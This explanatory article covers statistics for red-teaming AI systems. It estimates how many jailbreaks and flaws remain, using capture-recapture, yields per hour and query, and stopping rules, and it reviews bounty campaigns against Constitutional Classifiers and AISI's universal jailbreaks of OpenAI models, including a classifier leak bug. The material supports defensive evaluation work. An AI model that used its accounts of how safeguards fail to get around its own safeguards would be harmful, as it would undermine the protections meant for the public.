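Suppose a system has 40 undiscovered flaws and testers find 5% of them each week. Developers introduce three flaws a week and accidentally remove one. Testers find 40 × 0.05 = 2, so the number of undiscovered flaws changes by 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 each week. At these rates, testers can keep finding two flaws a week indefinitely and 40 will still be undiscovered.

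| Week | Found so far | Still undiscovered | Found as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| 50 | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| 200 | 400 | 40 | 91% |

If developers fix each flaw as soon as testers report it, the system in use in week 200 contains 40 flaws, all unknown to the testers, even though the last column makes the search look nearly complete. A growth model would be wrong in the opposite direction. Because the gaps between discoveries don't lengthen, the Jelinski-Moranda estimate of N would tend to be very large or infinite.

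If a new AI tool doubles λ to 10% a week, testers find four flaws in the first week, but their weekly yield then falls back toward two as the number of undiscovered flaws drops from 40 toward 20. The drop is about half complete after seven weeks. In the long run, the yield equals η − χ, the net rate at which flaws arrive, so a steady yield can't be used to estimate the testers' ability or the number of flaws that remain.

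The better tool also doesn't make the system safer unless developers can repair flaws as fast as testers find them. While U falls from 40 to 20, testers find 20 more flaws than they would have at the old pace. If developers can repair only two a week, those 20 stay in the system as a backlog. The system still has 40 flaws, but testers now know about half of them. Faghani's main concern is backlogs like this one, where known flaws accumulate faster than organizations can repair them.

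The model is useful for tracking the causes, but Faghani tested it only in simulations of networks of ordinary computer systems. It doesn't show how fast real developers introduce flaws, and it treats all the undiscovered flaws in a system as equally easy to find. It is also hard to apply to a language model because one round of retraining can add and remove many flaws at once.

### Calculating the share for each version

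A share found is easiest to interpret when it describes a single version:

share found in version v = known flaws present in v / all flaws present in v.

Suppose version 1 has 20 critical flaws and testers find 15. Developers fix 12 of those 15 and release version 2, which still has the three known flaws they didn't fix and the five that testers missed. It also has nine new flaws, for a total of 17. Testers then find two of the new flaws.

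- The share found in version 2 is (3 + 2)/17, or 29%.
- The cumulative share is (15 + 2)/(20 + 9), or 59%.
- Dividing every flaw found so far by the number in version 2 gives 17/17, or 100%.

The cumulative share correctly measures the fraction of all flaws to date that testers have found, but it includes 12 flaws that an attacker can no longer use. The 100% figure is meaningless because its numerator and denominator count different sets of flaws.

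The share of flaws found can depend heavily on whether repaired flaws are counted. Ozment and Schechter traced 140 OpenBSD vulnerabilities to the versions in which each was introduced and found. Of these, 132 had entered the code by the release of version 3.0. People had found 80 of the 132 (61%) by the release of version 3.1, but they had found 73 of those 80 before version 3.0 came out. If developers had repaired all 73 by then, version 3.0 contained 59 of the 132 flaws at release, and people found only seven of those 59 (12%) while it was the current version. Both percentages are upper limits, since some flaws may have remained undiscovered when the study ended.

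To calculate a share for each version, testers need to record which version every test used. When an update arrives, they should rerun all their earlier findings, several times each if the system's answers vary. They should carry over only the findings that still work, then add any new ones. They still have to estimate the denominator, and should use only tests of the new version to do so.

Mixing versions can ruin a capture-recapture estimate. Suppose team A finds 12 of 20 flaws, developers fix all 12, and team B then finds five of the remaining eight. The teams have no flaws in common, so the formula divides by zero, even if team B would have found many of the same flaws in the original version. Fixing flaws quickly also distorts Chao's method, because a flaw fixed after its first discovery can't be found again. Testers can avoid both problems by keeping an unpatched copy for the test while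 developers fix the version in use.

### What carries over to a retrained model

Successive versions of a program share much of their code, so a tester can often read the code to check whether an old flaw is still there. A retrained language model has to be tested again, and its weaknesses may have changed even if the developer meant to reproduce the old model exactly.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. For each of 25 training datasets, they used three language models that another project had trained from scratch. The three differed only in the random seed, which determines a model's starting values and the order in which it sees the data. Chang and colleagues then gave each model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. This produced 150 models (25 × 3 × 2), each with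 a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The researchers defined a model's vulnerability to a prompt as the fraction of its coherent answers that another AI model, acting as a judge, did not classify as refusals. They then measured how closely pairs of models' vulnerabilities to the same prompts correlated, after correcting for the noise in samples of 20. They also checked how often a jailbreak that worked on the first model at least 90% of the time was just as reliable on the second.

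| Difference between the two models | Correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated safety training only | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Trained again from scratch on the same data | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Trained from scratch on different data | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Retraining from scratch on the same data changed which jailbreaks worked almost as much as using different data did. Reusing the same seed hardly reduced this variation. Retraining one model twice from its original seed produced models with an average correlation of only 0.844. Tiny differences in how the chips calculate are enough to make two training runs diverge.

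The ranking of attacks changed too. The researchers compared 91 attack templates, which are standard wordings that can be wrapped around any harmful request. The best template for one model was also the best for the other in 67% of model pairs that differed only in safety training, but in only 27% of pairs that differed in their original training. Old attacks were still a good place to start. The 10% of prompts that broke one model most often broke another model, trained from scratch on the same data, about 93% as often.

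The judge made the models look much more vulnerable than they were. Two of the researchers labeled 400 responses from across the 150 models without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge caught about 98% of the responses they considered vulnerable, but only about 53% of the responses it flagged were vulnerable by their standard. The researchers therefore multiplied the judge's rates by the fraction of its flags that were correct, estimated separately for each of the two prompt sources. This lowered average vulnerability from 52.8% to 27.8%, with a 95% interval of 23.0% to 32.4%. Individual models ranged from 21.1% to 36.3%. The choice of data accounted for about half of the variation between models, the original training run for a third, and the order of the safety training for the rest.

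The correction barely affected the correlations, because multiplying all of a model's scores by the same number leaves a correlation unchanged. The correction also wouldn't detect mistakes the judge repeats on similar answers from closely related models. To check for this, the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. Models that shared their original training still resembled each other more closely. The difference in correlation was 0.156 with human labels and 0.203 with the judge's, so the judge may have exaggerated the effect but probably didn't create it.

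These results suggest that testers should reuse their list of attacks on a retrained model, but not their old estimate of the share of flaws found. Suppose they had found 75% of the old model's flaws, the pool stayed the same size, and known and unknown flaws carried over equally often. They would then know about 0.75 × 60.9%, or 46%, of the flaws in a model retrained from scratch, and about 56% if only the safety training were repeated.

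Those figures are only illustrative. The study counted exact prompts, and a technique that a tester can adapt would probably carry over more often. Some reliable jailbreaks will also have missed the nine-in-ten threshold on the second model by chance. But a real update usually changes more than the random seed, and developers may train the new model specifically to resist known attacks. Fewer known flaws might then survive, while undiscovered ones remained.

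### Whether finding flaws uses them up

Finding and fixing flaws is more worthwhile if it leaves noticeably fewer for attackers to find. Security researchers have argued for more than 20 years about whether it does, drawing almost entirely on ordinary software.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a 2004 workshop paper, Rescorla examined whether testers deplete the pool of flaws in a program. He treated each release as a separate pool with a fixed number of flaws, so depletion should make the rate of discovery fall as the release aged. He fitted straight lines and exponential curves to the discovery rates for four operating systems, each with between 39 and 111 recorded vulnerabilities. None of the fits showed a significant decline. When he instead grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. He concluded that the data could not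 rule out a constant rate of discovery.

Rescorla's argument that publishing a flaw may do more harm than good depends on testers only ever finding a small share of a program's flaws. In that case, an attacker is unlikely to rediscover any particular flaw. Publishing one alerts attackers to a weakness they would probably never have found, and many users are slow to install the fix. Rescorla assumed for simplicity that every remaining flaw was equally likely to be found next. Easy flaws are more likely to be rediscovered than this assumption implies, so his argument is weaker for them.

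Ozment and Schechter reached a different conclusion after tracking 87 vulnerabilities that were already in OpenBSD when their seven-and-a-half-year study period began. People reported 58 of them in the first half and 28 in the second (these add up to 86 because of where the count starts). The decline took six years to become statistically significant, and half of the reported flaws survived for at least 2.6 years. The slow decline may explain part of the disagreement with Rescorla, since two of his four systems had been available for only about three years. But the other two had been available for almost seven, and OpenBSD's developers may have been unusually thorough.

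Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws. They tried seven growth models, and only one fitted the data and predicted the next discovery acceptably. That model's discovery curve rises without limit, so it is a questionable basis for calculating a share of a finite pool. The decline in reports is stronger evidence than the percentage.

Even the decline could be due to fading interest in the old code, which would reduce reports even if there were still plenty of flaws to find. Vulnerability reports don't show how many people were searching, for how long, or how skilled they were. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that for two of the three open-source projects they examined, including Mozilla, the number of fixes moved in proportion to the number of people making them. Counts of fixes can therefore depend on how many people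 are fixing flaws as well as on how many flaws there are.

Later research mostly supported depletion, but found it slower than first thought. In the larger OpenBSD dataset, the decline started later and was more gradual than in the earlier data analyzed in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005). *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the analysis to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox, and concluded that both became less vulnerable with time, although newer developers didn't necessarily write more secure code.

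The Firefox data ended in 2020. Six years later, Claude Mythos Preview identified the 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in a single release. Some of those flaws may have been new, but the earlier improvement probably also reflected, in part, the limits of the people and tools searching at the time. Aas still expects AI to deplete the pool. He guesses that well-resourced projects could remove as much as 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026, but gives no data for that figure.

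The best evidence on stronger AI testers comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 companies that had access with 267 Chinese companies that could not get it. Vulnerability disclosures by the Glasswing companies rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese companies, or 36 a month per company. The increase was about 40% relative to 26 large non-Chinese companies over a shorter period, and that estimate was less certain.

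Reports from outside researchers as a whole roughly tripled, mostly because of newcomers, which is hard to reconcile with the pool running out. Outside researchers who had previously worked only on the Glasswing companies' code did report 57% fewer flaws there than expected based on researchers with no such history, which looks like depletion. But they also reported about two and a half times as many in other companies' code, so they may have moved their effort elsewhere.

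If the companies were removing flaws that attackers would otherwise have found, the number of zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before public disclosure) should eventually fall. Mosk found no change, but this result is also inconclusive. These companies had only about four zero-days a month, and attackers had probably prepared many of the attacks before the project began, so any effect may take much longer to appear.

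Mosk could observe only disclosures, not how many flaws were found or how many existed. Anthropic reported that its partners had identified more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month, most of which they had not yet disclosed. The project therefore shows that better testers could find many flaws that earlier searches had missed, but not what share of the total they found.

The software evidence supports slow depletion of the pool of flaws when old code stays the same and testers' abilities change gradually. At least 61% of the lines in the last version of OpenBSD that Ozment and Schechter studied had not changed since the first. There is less reason to expect slow depletion in language models, because training a model from scratch replaces all of its parameters. A model's flaws may not stay in place long enough for testers to deplete the pool.

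### Whose pool is it?

Better testers can find more flaws, so any report of the share found also needs to specify which testers it refers to. Suppose a team has found 18 of the 20 critical flaws that testers of its ability could realistically find, or 90%. Then a more capable AI model is released that could help testers find 45, including the original 20. The share found immediately drops to 18/45, or 40%. The 90% figure is still correct for testers without the new model, but it no longer applies to attackers who have it.

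A class of testers should be defined by their tools and models, expertise, access to the system and available effort. Someone who can read the source code or examine a model's internal workings may find flaws that are invisible from outside. A new attack method can also expose flaws in a system that had resisted long testing, so a developer should date any claim about the share of flaws found and reconsider it when attackers' abilities improve.

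When yield rises after an update, the new version may have more flaws or the testers may have become better. A developer can distinguish these explanations by having old and new testers search both versions with the same effort. Suppose they find the following numbers of critical flaws:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Old testers | 4 | 5 |
| New testers | 12 | 14 |

The old testers find 4 flaws in the old version, and the new testers find 14 in the new one. Most of this rise comes from better testing, since the new testers find 12 flaws even in the old version. Without that third count, the rise would look like a serious decline in security. With counts this small, the differences between the versions could be due to chance.

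This comparison works best with automated testers, since a developer can save a testing program and run it again without any memory of the earlier search. People remember what they found in the old version and will look for it in the new one, so a developer who relies on human testers would need separate groups of similar ability for the two versions.

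## Reading the figures from real red-teaming campaigns

Real campaigns rarely allow a comparison as clean as having old and new testers both test each version. Developers test successive systems with different people, questions and rewards, and they often report fewer than ten critical flaws. Readers need to know how much testing produced these figures and what besides the system changed between campaigns to interpret them.

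### The Constitutional Classifiers campaigns

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on its Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor conversations and block content that a written set of rules forbids. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first campaign, in which Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No submission got it to answer all ten in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

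The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants had spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. If each hour were an independent attempt, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of about one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours. Given the uncertainty in the hours alone, that limit could range from one per 1,100 hours to one per 2,500.

One submission did appear to succeed. A software error had let through up to 128 tokens of the answer after the classifier flagged it, so Sharma and colleagues attributed the success to the infrastructure and didn't count it against the classifiers. That is reasonable for a test of the classifiers alone, but in a test of the whole system it would count as one universal jailbreak, since an attacker could have exploited the same error.

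Cunningham and colleagues later tested four systems. The last-generation system has one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The exchange system has a single classifier that reads both together. The cascade saves money by screening every exchange with a cheap classifier and passing only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The production system replaces the cheap classifier with a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity.

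The main count was the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that drew adequate answers to at least six of eight questions. Effort was measured in queries, but only from users whose queries the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time, because the others might have joined for reasons other than red teaming. This filter is sensible, but it makes the measured effort depend partly on the system being tested. A classifier that refuses more often will put more users above the 5% threshold, which counts more queries and lowers the yield. The filter would also exclude the queries of a skilled tester who rarely triggered a refusal.

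| System | Model it guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Yield per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

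Cunningham and colleagues published the counts and yields but not the intervals, which come from the Poisson distribution. For the production system, the calculation is:

1. Let λ be the number of findings to expect from 198,000 queries.
2. The lower limit is the λ at which testers would have only a 2.5% chance of finding one or more. Solving 1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025 gives 0.0253.
3. The upper limit is the λ at which they would have only a 2.5% chance of finding one or none. Solving e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025 gives 5.57.
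4. Dividing both by 198 gives 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries.

### Whether the ranking holds

Cunningham and colleagues describe the production system as the most robust of the four. That may be true, but the counts alone don't establish it, because all four intervals overlap and the upper limit of the production system's interval is above the yield testers recorded for the last-generation system.

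Testers found 14 high-risk vulnerabilities in those two systems combined. If the two had the same true yield, testers would find at most one of the 14 in the production system about 15% of the time. If all four systems had the same true yield, differences as large as those in the table would arise by chance roughly a quarter of the time.

The evidence that the newer designs as a group improved on the last generation is somewhat better. Together they had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, or about 0.008 per thousand. If nothing had improved, a gap at least this large in their favor would occur about 4% of the time. This grouping is one of several that one could choose after seeing the results, so the 4% exaggerates the strength of the evidence.

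More testing would narrow the intervals, but a strong safeguard requires a lot of it. Thirteen findings are enough to estimate the last-generation system's yield to within a factor of about two. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and made one finding. At that pace, 13 findings would take about 22,600 hours and 2.6 million queries.

The intervals understate the true uncertainty because queries by one tester aren't independent. Someone who finds one jailbreak can often adapt it into another. Suppose six people produced the 13 findings in the last-generation system, with about two related findings each. There would then be six independent successes instead of 13, and the interval would widen from 0.010–0.032 to about 0.007–0.041.

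The campaigns also differed in ways that the intervals don't account for. The guarded model changed twice, although Cunningham and colleagues cite the earlier campaign to argue that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. For the cascade and production systems, they replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones, with their grading rubrics, for practice. They also raised the top reward to $35,000, paid extra for detailed answers and cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions.

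Practice questions and a higher top reward should increase the yield. Lower rewards for partial success could reduce it, because a tester whose attack gets answers to six questions has less reason to submit it. The net effect could be an increase or a decrease. With so few findings, two or three extra submissions would change the ranking.

None of these yields gives the share of flaws found. The share for the cascade may be known, though, under a stricter definition that counts only full universal jailbreaks. The bounty program found none, but outside experts did find universal jailbreaks. If those met the same standard, the program had found 0% of the pool, however large it was. Without the outside experts' results, the share would be unknown.

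### Time to first discovery

Some testers report how long they took to find the first critical flaw. This measure is easy to understand and, unlike a yield, doesn't require testers to keep testing after they find one.

Discovery times can mislead if they cover only the people who succeeded. The tester who found the production system's one high-risk vulnerability reported spending 30 hours on it. If that were typical, the full 1,736 hours of testing would have produced about 58 such findings rather than one. The successful tester may have been unusually skilled or lucky.

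The best-known figures of this kind come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. The report compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model and more than 7 hours on the later one, about 40 times as long.

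With one timing per model, the size of the increase is very uncertain. If discoveries arrive at random at a constant average rate, two models that are equally hard to break have a 2/(1 + r) chance of giving first-discovery times that differ by a factor of at least r. For an observed factor of 40, that chance is about 5%, and the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to 1,600.

The experts' methods are better evidence of progress than the ratio. They broke the earlier model with an attack that was already public but needed a new one to break the later model, so an attacker could no longer succeed just by copying what others had published.

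The time to first discovery can rise sharply even when almost all of the flaws remain. Suppose a system has one easy flaw that an expert finds in 10 minutes on average, and 50 hard ones that each take 350 hours on average. The average time to first discovery is about 10 minutes. If the developer fixes the easy flaw, it rises to 350/50 = 7 hours, about 40 times as long, but 50 of the 51 flaws remain.

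The figure also depends on what testers try to obtain and which company's model they test. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". On one model, his team needed about 5 hours for biological misuse requests and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. The 40-fold rise came from one of the most heavily defended categories, and AISI reports much less progress elsewhere.

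Testers' progress affects the comparison in the other direction. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders improve. If the team was better by the time it tested the later model, the 40-fold figure understates how much harder that model was to break. But AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so taking longer to break did not mean a system had no such jailbreak.

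### The figures for 2026

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, AISI's researchers still needed only six hours in 2026 to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the earlier safeguards. It also can't be compared with the seven hours in AISI's earlier report, which concerned biological misuse.

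GPT-5.6 had far more testing before its release in July 2026. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing on specialized chips) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The strongest jailbreak found this way at first worked on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. Four private red-teaming organizations also tested the system for more than a month, and OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything they found.

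Yet AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix these too, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The fall from 10% to zero therefore showed that one attack had stopped working, but it didn't show how many others remained. Ordinary attackers would probably have needed longer than AISI's testers, who had advantages such as access to the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations.

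A result from two months later looks much better. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), four private organizations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, an attack had to get help that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI also considered how much of its ability the model kept under the attack. The second criterion matters because some jailbreaks make a model much less competent. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other.

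But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop software exploits. OpenAI added mitigations but didn't report whether these jailbreaks met the criteria it had set for the outside teams. Its internal testers could read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, while the outside teams received feedback on which requests the safeguards had blocked. The number of jailbreaks found in Astra therefore depends on whether OpenAI's internal findings are included and which criteria a jailbreak must meet.

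The computing figures for the two models can't be used to compare yields. OpenAI attributes about 200,000 GPU-hours to one part of its automated testing of Astra, which includes the computing used by Astra but not by the programs attacking it. Those programs had also become more efficient since GPT-5.6. Astra's testing could have been more effective than GPT-5.6's on a smaller budget, or it could have been less effective.

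OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rates were therefore 8.5% and 41%. The size of the improvement depends on how OpenAI chose the tests. The system card describes a similar fixed set of prompts that OpenAI designed to defeat its earlier models. A new model can look better than an old one on such a set simply because nobody has yet designed prompts to defeat the new one.

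Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, states that the company had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This finding is more reassuring the more testing the company did.

The number of flaws found also depends on what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5's safeguards soon after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. Someone counting jailbreaks in the model's first week would have recorded one or none, depending on whose definition they used.

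Some published counts come from systems that were changing during the test. Between May and August 2025, AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response as the testing continued. The total includes flaws from several versions, so it doesn't describe any one of them. AISI has also reported finding "dozens of vulnerabilities" in its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic. That shows the work was useful, but readers can't calculate a yield without knowing how much effort went into testing each version.

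### Why a yield falls

A drop in new findings may mean that few flaws remain, as developers hope, but it can have several other causes. Suppose testers find 10 new critical vulnerabilities in the first 500 hours of a campaign and 2 in the next 500. If the discovery rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time, so something has probably changed.

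| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Few flaws remain within these testers' reach | New testers of equal skill, who don't know the earlier findings, mostly rediscover known flaws |
| Testers are tired | The same people take longer than before to find planted flaws of equal difficulty |
| The best testers have left | The yield holds steady among those who took part throughout |
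| Incentives are weaker | The yield recovers in a randomly chosen group that gets higher rewards |
| The scope is narrower | The yield doesn't fall when reviewers judge every report by the original rules |
| Each idea takes more queries | The yield per query falls, but the yield per hour doesn't |

Counting repeat finds is a simple first check on why testers are finding fewer new flaws. If they had 20 successful attacks in each half of the campaign, including repeats, they were still as good at breaking the system but kept finding flaws they already knew, which suggests that few others were within reach. If successes fell from 20 in the first half to 4 in the second, testers were succeeding less often overall, which points to fatigue, departures or weaker incentives. The check works only if testers record repeats and have no reason to avoid them, so it is unreliable when a bounty pays only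 for new flaws.

New testers make the check more reliable, but they need to be as skilled as the old ones without missing the same kinds of flaws. AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 even though four other teams had been testing the system for weeks.

When a developer changes the rewards and the system at the same time, as happened in Anthropic's campaigns, the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. A developer could keep the old rewards for a randomly chosen half of the testers. If that half submits more attacks that get the system to answer six or seven questions than the other half does, the new rewards explain at least part of the fall in reported vulnerabilities.

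A narrower scope is easier to detect because reviewers can check the original reports. If the threshold for counting an attack rises from six questions to all eight, a campaign that keeps producing six-question attacks will appear to have stopped finding flaws. Developers should therefore keep the reports they reject and the reason for each rejection.

The number of queries per idea matters more as testers automate their work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's experts using a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until its safeguards failed. Suppose a tester who used to write and send 20 queries an hour switches to a program that sends 2,000 an hour, and still finds one flaw every 50 hours. The yield per query falls by a factor of 100, although the system is no harder to break. Reporting effort in both queries and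 hours would show that the yield per hour had not changed.

### What a report should state

A reader can interpret a discovery rate only if the report gives the information behind it. The following entries describe an invented campaign:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Jailbreaks that make a chat assistant answer eight fixed questions about chemical weapons, through the public interface |
| Version | Release 3.2, with no changes during the test, March 2 to 27 |
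| Counting unit | One technique; two reviewers decide whether prompts share a technique |
| Severity threshold | Adequate answers to at least six of the eight questions in at least five of ten trials |
| Effort | 20 testers working separately for 60 hours each, or 1,200 hours in total; 96,000 queries |
| Tester skill | Professional red teamers with at least two years' experience, using publicly available AI models |
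| Distinct findings | 9 critical vulnerabilities, all confirmed by outside reviewers |
| Repeat encounters | 4 found by one tester each, 2 by two testers, 3 by three or more |
| Yield and interval | 7.5 per 1,000 hours (95% interval 3.4 to 14.2) |
| Bound on the share found | At most about 70%, or about 94% after allowing for chance; assumes that testers worked independently and reviewers matched techniques correctly |

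The bound comes from Chao's formula, which gives a minimum of about 12.8 vulnerabilities in the pool. With only nine findings, chance has a large effect on that minimum. Its approximate 95% interval starts at about 9.5, so these results barely rule out a nearly complete search. The report gives no lower limit on the share found because that would require an assumption about the flaws that are hardest to find.

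The repeat encounters also show that the campaign's average yield overstates what more of the same testing is likely to find. Four of the nine techniques were each found by only one of the 20 testers, so the Good-Turing estimate is 4/20 = 0.2 new techniques from the next tester. At 60 hours per tester, that is about 3.3 per 1,000 hours, less than half the average.

### A stopping rule fixed in advance

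A team that decides when to stop by watching its results will tend to stop during a gap in findings that is due to chance. Suppose testers find one new critical vulnerability per 100 hours on average, and this rate never falls. They plan to stop after the first 100-hour block in which they find nothing new. Each block has a 37% chance of being empty, so the team has about a 99% chance of stopping within 1,000 hours. It may then conclude that the system has become harder to break.

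Stopping when an estimate is precise enough is safer than stopping when the result looks good. AISI has released an open-source tool, optstop, that continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. This approach suits tests with many successes and failures. When critical findings are rare, waiting for a precise yield can take far too long, as with the 22,600 hours for Anthropic's production system.

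A team can instead set a limit on the yield and decide beforehand how it will test whether the system meets it. For the invented campaign, the rule might be:

1. Complete the planned 1,200 hours, whatever testers find, and fix the known vulnerabilities.
2. Run a confirmation round of 410 hours on the repaired version, with new testers of the same skill.
3. If the round reveals no new critical vulnerability, stop and report a yield below one per 100 hours for that version.
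4. If it reveals one or more, fix them and run another round, up to a maximum of three.
5. If all three rounds reveal something, stop and report that the system did not meet the limit.

Each round lasts 410 hours to account for the three chances to pass. If the true yield were one flaw per 100 hours, a round would be empty with probability e^(−4.1), or about 1.7%, so the chance of at least one empty round in three would be about 5%. A team with only one chance would need just 300 hours for the same 5% risk. If it ran three 300-hour rounds and reported the first empty one, its chance of wrongly passing the system would rise to about 14%.

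The rule can also fail a system that meets the limit. At the invented campaign's estimated yield of 3.3 per 1,000 hours, testers would find nothing in only about a quarter of rounds, and the system would pass within three rounds about 59% of the time. Longer rounds would make passing less likely, because testers would have more time to find something. A team that wanted fewer false alarms could allow one finding per round, but it would then need longer rounds to support the same limit.

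The calculation treats hours as independent, so the team should spread each round over many testers, such as 41 people working separately for 10 hours each. It should also publish the rule before testing begins and report every round, including failed ones. Otherwise readers can't tell whether an empty round was the first attempt or the best of several.
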